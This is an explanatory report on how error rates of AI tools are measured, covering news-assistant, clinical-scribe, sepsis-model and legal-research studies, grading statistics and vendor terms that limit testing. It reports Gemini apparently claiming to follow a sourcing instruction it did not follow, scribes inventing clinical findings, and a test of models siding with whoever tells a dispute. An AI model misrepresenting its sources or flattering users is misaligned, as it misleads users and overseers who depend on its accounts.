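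A drop of 14 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but the test had also changed. The BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have made the later results look worse. It also had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance with samples of this size.

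The figures for quotations are not directly comparable because they are percentages of different things. In the first round, 13% of the *quotations* taken from BBC articles were altered or absent from the article, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). The 12% in the table is a share of *answers* that contained quotations.

The EBU has not kept up this pace of testing. In its press release for the second round, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when it called for stronger AI governance in July 2026, the figures in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still dated from October 2025.

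The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026). Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the core falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to all of it. Repeating the questions daily also revealed inconsistencies that asking each question once would have missed.

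NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on foreign propaganda. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that the chatbots did better. In the EBU and BBC study, the journalists did not grade search results or their own broadcasters' articles on the same scale as the assistants' answers, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant is worse than the alternatives.

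### "Use NPR sources where possible"

Each question in the EBU and BBC study began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test. The instruction suits the broadcasters' aim of seeing how assistants treat their journalism. It is less suited to estimating how often ordinary users get a bad answer, since most people presumably don't name a broadcaster when they ask a question.

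The instruction may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by attributing information to the broadcaster without linking to its work. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been claiming to follow the instruction without actually doing so. The other assistants received the same instruction, and none made such claims in more than 4% of answers, so this is still a fault in Gemini. But users who don't name a source may see it less often.

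The instruction could also have helped the assistants by steering them towards reliable reporting. The broadcasters could have measured its effect by asking some of the questions without it.

### Broadcasters grading answers about themselves

Journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant distorts their employer's work. A grader at Spain's RTVE noticed that ChatGPT had described the politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation", a difference that an outside grader might have missed.

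But broadcasters have an interest in the result: in the same report, they ask regulators to hold AI companies to account and demand more control over how assistants use their content. The organisers hid the assistants' names from the graders, which limits favouritism between companies but doesn't prevent graders from being harsh on AI in general. The Dutch broadcaster NOS, for example, objected to ChatGPT describing some climate measures as "positive", because readers might attribute the judgement to NOS. A grader with no stake in NOS's reputation might not have objected.

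The study had some protection against overcounting. Graders worked from shared definitions and examples, and a team at each broadcaster reviewed every significant problem its journalists had recorded. The review could remove false alarms but was less likely to find errors the journalists had missed, so it probably lowered the rates.

The share of answers with a significant problem still ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. The share with a significant accuracy problem ranged from 8% to 40%. The assistants may work better in some languages, and some graders may be stricter. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers, so chance also contributes to the differences. Broadcasters that share a language could separate these explanations by grading each other's answers. In the report on the first round, the BBC suggested that regular tests "may sit best with a regulator or research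 institute".

Reuters asked the companies for comment on the second round, but its story, which The News published as *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, relied on earlier statements. Google had said that it welcomes feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said that they were working to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for its Deep Research mode. That figure doesn't contradict the broadcasters' results, because it comes from a test of short factual questions and the broadcasters used the free version, which is a different product. In these statements, none of the companies addressed the grading or the instruction to use particular sources.

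### Ontario's test of AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested scribes before approving 20 vendors from which health-care providers could buy. Each vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from two public health bodies assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later reviewed their comments and counted three types of error:

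- **Invented content:** nine of the 20 scribes added something that nobody had said, such as a referral for therapy or the finding "no masses found".
- **Wrong details:** 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- **Omissions:** 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note, and six did so in both.

These figures are shares of vendors. They are often higher than the shares of notes with the same errors, because a scribe is counted if either of its two notes has the error. According to the published counts, eleven scribes omitted something from one note and six from both, so 23 of the 40 notes (58%) had omissions. The share of notes with wrong drugs could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

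The vendors also processed the recordings themselves and submitted the notes. They signed a statement that the notes were unedited, but the auditor points out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best version, so real performance at the time may have been worse.

Accuracy had little effect on which AI scribe vendors Supply Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, but with no minimum score, a vendor could get zero and still be approved. Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give accuracy more weight, though it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

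Critics of the audit objected more to its age than to its counts. Will Falk, a health-care consultant quoted by CanHealth (2026), said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated and that clinicians are expected to review the notes in every serious deployment. The audit is a poor guide to current scribes, and it measured drafts before doctors had corrected them. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, doctors who use scribes argued that the bigger problem was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' self-reporting.

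### Which errors could hurt a patient?

The auditor sorted the scribes' errors by type but did not grade their clinical severity. Errors of the same type can have very different consequences. An invented order for a blood test may lead to an unnecessary test, while an invented "no masses found" may lead another doctor to stop looking for a tumour. Either error would put a scribe among the nine that invented content.

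Clinicians could grade severity by deciding whether each error would change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it, then report a separate rate for the errors that would. The journalists' distinction between "some" and "significant" issues is a simpler version of this, where the harm is misleading a reader. Omissions need to be graded the same way, since leaving out a patient's suicidal thoughts is far worse than leaving out a mild cold.

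A rate for severe errors will always look better than a rate for all errors, and it depends on what the graders count as severe. A developer that advertises a severe-error rate should also publish its definition of "severe" and the rate for all errors. This is relevant to the case Texas brought against a maker of clinical AI.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model produces a score rather than text, so its errors are missed cases and false alarms.

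In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1.

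The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, but a hospital has to pick a score that triggers an alert. The review *Transforming sepsis management* therefore calls for two further measures at that threshold: sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of patients with an alert who had sepsis. These correspond to sensitivity and precision in a literature search.

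At the threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% (843 of 2,552) and a positive predictive value of 12% (843 of 6,971). Among 1,000 patients, about 66 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise 159 false alarms.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Results at some hospitals therefore matched the developer's range, while at least one hospital found the model no better than chance. The scoring method can also change the result, because the model updates its score throughout a stay and a researcher can grade either each patient's highest score or every score separately.

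Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version applied the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a 2026 test of the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems, where its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92. That is clearly better than the Michigan result, though the patients were different.

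The researchers still found many alerts and a low positive predictive value. Even a good model has this problem when the condition is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of everyone else. It raises 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so nearly four in five alerts are wrong. Results also varied widely between institutions, and the researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

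### What the graders can check against

A news grader can tell whether a quotation is genuine by comparing the answer with the article it cites. But the article may be wrong or out of date. Copilot, for instance, cited a 2006 BBC story as evidence that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way. The journalists therefore also had to know what was true on the day of the answer, and some reported that a single answer could take hours to check. No document could show whether an answer lacked context, so they relied on editorial judgement.

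Checking an AI scribe's note against a recording makes it easier to identify what the scribe invented, at least in a simulation. In a real consultation, a doctor might examine a patient, find no masses and say nothing. If the scribe then wrote "no masses found", the recording could not show whether this was an invention or a correct guess. A clinician also has to decide which omissions matter, because the recording can't show what belonged in the note.

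Researchers can take sepsis diagnoses from hospital records, so they could test the model on tens of thousands of stays, while Ontario's evaluators read 40 notes. But the diagnosis depends on which definition of sepsis the researchers use, and treatment can change the outcome. If a doctor responds to an alert with antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, researchers may count a useful warning as a false alarm.

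## How far do questions, prompts and graders decide the result?

Test design can change an error rate more than the choice of product does. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5, with reasoning and web browsing on, got 4.5% of its claims wrong in real ChatGPT conversations. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) put difficult questions to the same model without search, and counted 46.9% of its claims on legal questions and 87.3% on scientific research questions as hallucinated. The two tests used different questions, settings and definitions of an error.

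### The mix of questions

Suppose a tool errs on 10% of routine questions and 40% of hard ones. Its overall error rate depends on how many of each it faces:

Even mix: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%

Nine in ten routine: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%

A buyer who knows roughly what its staff ask can do this calculation, called reweighting, with any study that publishes a separate rate for each type of question.

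A different mix of questions can't, on its own, explain the hallucination rate of about 10% that Thomson Reuters's internal tests implied for Westlaw. In Stanford's 2024 tests, Westlaw's rate ranged from 17% on requests for simple facts to 41% on questions that depended on place or date, so reweighting the groups can't bring the average below 17%. To reach 10%, customers' questions would also have to be easier within each group.

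The mix of questions can also affect the ranking. In Vals AI's October 2025 test, only 14 of the 200 questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Scores on those 14 were 14 points lower on average, but ChatGPT's did not drop. If half of a firm's questions were of this kind, the average score would fall by about six points and ChatGPT's would not change. Only four points separated the best AI product from the worst, so ChatGPT might well rank first at such a firm, although 14 questions are too few to be confident of that.

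### Hard questions or real ones?

Researchers write hard questions partly because easy ones stop being informative. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 with web search gets 95% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answer key is wrong about 3% of the time. A harder set can still distinguish good models from better ones, but its error rate is weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary use.

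OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives rates for both difficult conversations and ordinary use, though they measure content that breaks the company's rules, not false statements. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time in a test using conversations that earlier models had handled badly. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, OpenAI took a random sample of past conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the new replies automatically. It forecast disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of replies. The first rate is more than 70 times the second, mostly because few ordinary conversations come close to breaking the rule. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations "are not representative of average production traffic".

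No outsider could have made that forecast, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Even its sample leaves out users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Outsiders have the same problem in law. Magesh and colleagues add that the mix of legal questions changes as lawyers work out what the tools are good for, and that it depends on what vendors say about reliability. A lawyer who has read that a tool is free of hallucinations may trust it with harder questions.

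Magesh and colleagues therefore want vendors to be open about the questions they receive. A vendor could do this without publishing any client's question, by releasing only the share of queries of each type. Outside researchers could then reweight their own results.

### The same prompt by two routes

Developers offer most models both as a chat product and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions directly. Researchers usually test through the API because it is faster, but readers then apply the scores to the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much scores differ between the two.

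Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompts by both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using prompts from nine benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience. They ran every prompt five times, in a new chat each time, and submitted it by both routes within seconds so that an update could not affect only one of them. They turned off memory and web search. Gemini had no switch for search, so they told it not to search.

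All seven systems did worse in the chat interface than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Answers were also slightly less consistent in the chat interface, where two runs of the same question got the same mark 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

Some gaps were much larger than the average. One benchmark tests whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story of a personal dispute, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on it in the chat interface than through the API. On a common-sense test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but fell just behind it in chat. The order of the systems on AA-Omniscience hardly changed, probably because their scores were already far apart.

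Wang and colleagues could not find the cause of the gap. Chat products add hidden instructions to each conversation, so the team added publicly circulating versions of those instructions to its API prompts. This narrowed the average gap by only 0.1 points, and adjusting the models' randomness and reasoning settings did not reliably close it. The companies do not reveal exactly which model answers each chat, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

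Vals tested most of the legal products through APIs, so lawyers using the normal interface may get slightly worse answers than its scores suggest. The Stanford team used an API only for GPT-4, which may have made that model look slightly better. A gap of three or four points would not overturn either study's main findings, and nobody has checked whether legal products show such a gap. Whether the API or the chat product gives better results can also depend on the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of harmful chatbot behaviour, found GPT-4o nearly twice as bad through the API, while GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the chat product.

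### Search, conversations and false premises

Turning search on or off can matter far more. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the Stanford study and added questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming. They told each model to cite a source for every factual claim, then used a second model to generate two follow-up questions. The table gives the percentage of claims, or of whole responses for programming, that they counted as hallucinated.

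| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |

(The GPT-5.2 figures are for its reasoning mode.)

Search helped both models a great deal on research and medical questions, but it did not help GPT-5.2 on legal ones. It reduced wrong references more than it reduced unsupported statements about the sources. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a wrong reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of claims still contained something the source did not support. This is partly because many papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

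The error rates also rose as conversations went on, except in programming. A model's earlier answers are part of the input for its next one, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared in later ones. In programming, the follow-up questions were usually narrower than the first, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes.

Medical consultations show a larger effect. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 board exam cases into conversations in which the model had to question a simulated patient. The fifteen systems tested scored roughly 13 to 39 points lower than when they read the whole case at once. Scores also varied by seven or eight points with the patient's level of education. Asking good questions is a separate skill from making a diagnosis, so the drop does not mean that the models knew less medicine. But anyone who uses a chatbot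 for medical advice depends on both skills.

Stanford and Vals tested legal tools with single questions, and Vals concedes that lawyers don't usually work that way. A real conversation could raise the error rate, as Fan and colleagues found, or lower it if the lawyer notices a mistake and corrects the tool.

For questions with a false premise, the result depends on the kind of falsehood. Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often about the invented items and made more things up about the real ones, perhaps because their training data contained just enough about an obscure paper for them to guess. A test that relies on invented judges and cases could therefore understate the risk with obscure real cases. Models are more easily misled by a false detail planted in the question. According to the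 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, models given simulated medical cases with one false detail often elaborated on it, and a cautionary instruction reduced this but did not stop it.

### Wording and luck

Changes in wording tend to alter individual answers more than overall scores. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) tested each question in a set of PhD-level science questions 100 times. Being polite to the model clearly helped on some questions and hurt on others, but made almost no difference across the whole set. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), only a minority of models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question and five paraphrases of it. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested the popular technique of telling a model that it belongs to a particular profession, which changed scores on 280 questions by 1.8, 0.0 and 0.4 points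 in three runs.

Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) reports five identical runs of 28 physics software tasks on ten model set-ups. Of the 280 combinations of task and set-up, 49 switched between pass and fail at least once, but no set-up's total number of passes varied by more than three. An overall rate is therefore fairly steady, but one answer to one question is weak evidence, whether it appears in Greg Lambert's LinkedIn post about the *Obergefell* question or in any other screenshot of a chatbot's mistake.

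Close rankings need repeated runs as well. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) ran 30 trials for each configuration, and the best model beat its nearest rival in only 88% of head-to-head runs. A single run would fail to rank the better model first about one time in eight. Vals put each question to each product at least three times for this reason.

### "They prompted it wrong"

The evidence above mostly suggests that prompt phrasing does not explain researchers' bad results, although vendors and their customers often blame bad prompts. Clever wording moved average scores by a point or two, while the hallucination rate Stanford measured for Westlaw was more than 20 points above the error rate that Thomson Reuters implied. However, the wording experiments mostly used science questions with fixed answers, and open-ended legal research could be more sensitive to wording.

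The complaint is fairer when it concerns settings or features. It applies to Seifi and Seyfi's test of references, which ran without web search. Vals also asked for a survey of all fifty states as if it were an ordinary question, and every participant struggled with it. Vals says a feature designed for such surveys should do much better, and a customer who had paid for that feature would presumably use it.

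Criticism of the prompts is much less fair when the researchers did what customers do. Vendors invite lawyers to type questions into the legal products in plain language. If a product only works well with a carefully constructed prompt, that is a property of the product, and the vendor could build the prompt in. Users also can't write a prompt to correct for a mistake they don't know they are making. For example, one of Vals's questions named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law. Vals dropped the question because the error was unintended, but lawyers make slips like this too, so it may have been one of the more realistic questions in the set.

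Researchers could settle most of these arguments by running two versions of each question, one worded as an ordinary user would type it and one approved by the vendor. Buyers could see from the difference how much they would gain by training their staff.

### Do the graders agree?

Most graders mark answers against a rubric, a written set of rules. Blinding helps keep their expectations from affecting the marks. Vals removed links to the vendors' own databases so that its graders could not tell which product had written an answer. The fourth grader who rechecked a sample of the Stanford answers had learned the rubric only by reading it, so the recheck also tested whether a newcomer could apply it.

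That grader's categories matched the original ones on 41 of the 48 answers, or 85.4%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77. Chance agreement must have been about 37%, which is plausible with three categories. The graders therefore achieved 49 of the 63 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

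The correction matters most when errors are rare. Suppose two graders each mark 5% of answers as wrong at random. They will agree on 90.5% of answers (0.95² + 0.05²), but their kappa is zero.

A kappa of 0.77 is good for work this complicated, but it comes from only 48 answers, so the underlying rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. The graders disagreed on 15% of answers, nearly as high as Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate. The 17% figure still has some value, because disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out, and some concern only whether an answer was accurate or incomplete. But the disagreement is a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points between products.

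Graders can also agree with each other and be wrong. In the Stanford-led test on unemployment law, the official answer key omitted 135 state laws that one of the tools found. Graders using that key would all have marked those answers as errors, and their agreement would have produced a perfect kappa.

### Correcting a model's marks

Human grading is slow. In Fan and colleagues' study, two postgraduates took about ten hours to check just over 120 claims, and a model checked the rest. A model grader can miss errors or flag good answers.

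Suppose a tool answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, a true error rate of 10%. The grader catches 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 5% of correct ones. It therefore flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 correct ones, and reports an error rate of 12.5%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians devised in the 1970s for imperfect medical screening tests. For error rates, it is:

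True rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

(12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 10%

The size and direction of the distortion depend on how good the tool is. With the same grader:

| True error rate | Reported error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% |

If a grader's mistakes aren't corrected for, good tools look worse than they are and bad tools look better. A tool that errs a tenth as often as its rival then appears to err nearly half as often.

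The correction requires people to mark a sample of answers so that researchers can estimate how often the grader is wrong, and that estimate adds uncertainty. If people marked 100 wrong answers and 100 good ones, the corrected rate of 10% would have a margin of about five points either way, even if the tool had answered a million questions. If the same people had marked 200 of the tool's answers directly, the margin would have been about four points. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven model graders they examined was accurate enough on that data to do better than using the same human effort for direct grading, though one was on an easier benchmark. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that corrected rates can become unstable when the human-marked sample is small.

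The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on the sample and on the test. Fan and colleagues compared their grader with two people on ten responses, all about research papers. The grader agreed with the human verdict in 87.9% of judgments about whether a source supported a claim, while the two people agreed with each other in 92.5%. They then used the grader for law and medicine too. If it misreads court decisions more often than papers, the legal rates in the table above are off by an unknown amount.

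### How much could be chance?

Even with perfect graders, a different set of similar questions would give a slightly different rate. For a rate p measured on n independent questions, the usual 95% margin is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

An error rate of 17% on 202 questions has a margin of error of 5.2 points, which gives a range of about 12% to 22%. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. The margin is far wider for small groups of questions. Westlaw's tool failed on 9 of 20 requests to state a well-known rule, a rate of 45% with a margin of 22 points.

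The formula overstates the precision when results come in clusters. Fan and colleagues judged up to 1,500 claims per model in each subject except programming, but those claims came from only 100 conversations. At a rate of 33%, the margin would be 2.4 points for 1,500 independent claims and 9 points for 100, and the true margin lies between the two. Asking one question five times has the same limitation, because it averages out the model's randomness but not the luck of which questions the researchers chose.

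The margin also doesn't account for anything discussed earlier in this section, so the range of 12% to 22% applies only to questions like Stanford's, with answers marked the way Stanford marked them.

If a tool makes no errors at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. A better approach is to look for the highest error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run:

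(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

No errors in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. Lexis+ AI made no errors on the 20 well-known rules, but its true rate on such questions could still be about 14%. (The shortcut gives 15%, as it is slightly off for small n.)

A company that wants to say its tool makes fewer than 1 error in 100,000 needs about 300,000 independent results with no errors. If one error turns up, it needs about 475,000. At the pace of the two postgraduates, checking 300,000 claims would take about 25,000 hours. A model could check them quickly, but if it wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, people would have to sort through about 15,000 false alarms.

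Measuring very low rates is difficult even for a developer with plenty of data. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its harassment policy, and cautioned that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. A labeller that wrongly flagged 1 good reply in 10,000 would add 10 per 100,000 to the measured rate, which is more than the forecast itself.

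### Preregistration, held-back questions and dated versions

Preregistration stops researchers from choosing questions after seeing the answers, which mattered for the Westlaw results. The Stanford team's list of questions was already two months old when the team gained access to the product, so the team could not have picked questions to make it look bad. But a preregistered list can still be unrepresentative, and preregistration does not improve the grading.

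Keeping test questions unpublished helps prevent a tool from scoring well because it was trained on them or corrected for them. Models learn from the web, where published questions and answers end up, and a vendor can also correct the particular mistakes in a study without fixing their cause. Most of the legal questions in *HalluHard* were already public when Fan and colleagues used them, so some models may have been trained on them. Withholding questions only partly protects tests of commercial products because, as Magesh and colleagues note, researchers can test these tools only by sending the questions to the vendor. They could still look for memorisation by comparing a newer version's scores on the published and unpublished halves of their set, where a much better score on the published half would be suspicious.

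The products keep changing, so an error rate needs to be tied to a dated version. Magesh and colleagues saw answers change during their study, particularly those of Lexis+ AI. If researchers record the date, version and settings, readers can at least tell which product the rate describes. Repeating the test shows when the rate stopped being accurate. *GardenBench* (2026) is a set of tests that costs less than $50 to run, so researchers can afford to give a model the same prompts every day and notice when its answers change. If the grader is a model, they need to record the date of its version too. OpenAI warns against comparing its latest scores with those in older reports, because its graders and test sets have changed along with the models.

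## Who gets to test the products, and on what terms?

Researchers can test an AI product as ordinary customers, with special access from its developer, or in an evaluation that the developer commissions. Customers test the product that lawyers use, but developers usually forbid automated queries, so these tests stay small. The other two routes allow larger and deeper tests but give the developer more control over who runs the tests and what they publish. No public body regularly tests legal research tools, so outsiders depend on the terms that developers offer.

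### Testing as a customer

The Stanford team (Magesh and colleagues) tested Lexis+ AI as ordinary users. LexisNexis did not choose the testers or see the questions in advance, and it had no obvious chance to give them a better version than other customers got. But the team had to follow the company's terms, and it cites section 2.2, which banned queries sent by software, as part of the reason it used only 202 questions. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since June 5, still ban such queries without the company's written permission (section 1.2(a)). Another clause bans outside AI agents from logging in or asking questions.

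Entering questions by hand limits what a test can show. If it takes three minutes to paste in a question and save the answer, 202 questions take about ten hours per product. Collecting the 300,000 answers needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000 would take 15,000 hours, not counting grading.

LexisNexis also lets only a subscriber's own people log in, including employees, students and contractors who work exclusively for it. A university can use its students as testers, but a law firm can't lend its account to a testing company. Customers generally may not store copyrighted material, such as a treatise, for more than ninety days, which makes it harder to keep the evidence behind a disputed grade. They may put LexisNexis material into another AI tool only for incidental use, so a tester might not be allowed to have a model read the cited sources and grade hundreds of answers.

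The table compares these terms with Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023), Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT for individuals.

| Terms | Queries sent by software | Other limits on use | Publishing test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, June 2026 | Only with written permission | Ordinary course of business | No ban |
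| Thomson Reuters, November 2023 | Scraping and automatic connections only with written permission | Internal business purposes | No explicit ban, but a broad rule on "performance information" |
| Harvey, January 2026 | No automated scraping of answers | No sharing of logins, even within a firm | No ban in the usage rules |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | No automatic extraction of answers | No bypassing of safety measures | No ban, and users own the answers |

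The Thomson Reuters rule is the least clear. Customers may not publish the company's property, which it defines to include "statistical compilations and performance information" derived from their use of its services. Taken literally, that could cover an error rate. The drafters may have meant only usage statistics, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against publishing. The company updated its US terms on September 1, 2026, according to its *Customer Contracting Hub*. Its *AI Usage Policy* (2026), a separate January document, does not mention test results but allows customers to use the AI features only for their "intended use". The company could argue that this excludes trick questions, such as the Stanford one about stealing sunlight from a solar panel.

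General AI companies make tests easier to automate by offering APIs. OpenAI has separate business terms for its API. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let API customers build their own software on its models, and mainly restrict building rival products and reverse engineering. But Wang and colleagues found that scores from the API can differ from those in the chat interface, so API tests may not measure the product most people use. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also ban automatic extraction.

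A tester who breaks the rules can lose access. LexisNexis may suspend a customer without notice for a breach, and it may end any agreement for convenience with ten days' notice. Suspending a university could also cut off its students and staff, who use the same database. OpenAI may close an account if it decides that the use could harm the company, though the user can appeal.

### Bans on publishing results

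Database companies have gone further and banned customers from publishing test results. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, traces the practice to 1982, when David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues compared the speed of several databases. Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt recalled that Oracle's Larry Ellison phoned the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university did not fire him, but database companies soon added the ban to their licences, where it became known as the DeWitt clause.

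*The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003) lists Microsoft, Oracle and Sybase among the companies that forbade the publication of benchmarks they had not approved. Databricks dropped its own clause in *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) and asked the rest of the industry to do the same. Many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests, according to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, a post for the database company PlanetScale.

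Vendors reasonably worry that someone who sets up a database badly will get slow times that are not the product's fault. A similar problem arose when Vals AI's fifty-state question was put to tools through their ordinary research feature. But a vendor with the power to approve results can approve only the flattering ones. The vendors' right to withdraw from Vals AI's reports has a similar effect, except that a DeWitt clause also covers tests the vendor never agreed to join. A tester can address the worry about setup by publishing the settings and giving the vendor space to reply.

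### Testing by invitation

A developer can lift these restrictions for testers it trusts, but it can also refuse, as Thomson Reuters did three times with the Stanford team. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, describe a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes. Researchers without a contact there might hear nothing back. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already do such research, so it can't show how common favouritism is and leaves out anyone who gave up before starting.

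A tester may also get a reduced version of the product. Harvey's *Evaluation Terms of Service* (2026), which cover its free trials, exclude custom workflows and some research modules, so a poor score in a trial might not apply to the version that law firms pay for. Users must follow Harvey's instructions and use the trial for their own business purposes, and Harvey can end it immediately if it believes they are not acting in good faith. A researcher who signed up only to count errors could therefore lose access.

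LexisNexis treats non-public information about unreleased products as confidential, so a tester who finds a serious error before release may not be free to report it.

In a commissioned evaluation, the developer arranges for an outside organisation to test the product. The evaluator may see internal documents, or versions of a model that customers cannot use. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) gives the view of the large AI developers that belong to the Forum. It recommends such assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's own evaluations and to add expertise. That wording gives the developer much discretion over when to commission an assessment, and the developer may also choose the evaluator and the questions.

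Magesh and colleagues point to face recognition and hiring software, where vendor-led audits missed serious accuracy and fairness problems. Having no outside evaluation is worse. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI, said at a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

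Large customers can run their own evaluations. The law firm Paul Weiss tested Harvey but published no results or figures, as Magesh and colleagues note. Its findings may have helped its own lawyers, but a small firm choosing between the same products could not use them.

### Why vendors set limits

Vendors have good reasons for some of these restrictions. LexisNexis licenses some of its material from other publishers, and some of its databases contain personal information protected by privacy law. To the company, a script that sends thousands of queries may look like a rival copying the database. Automated queries also cost money to answer, and Thomson Reuters reserves the right to limit heavy use to keep its services responsive.

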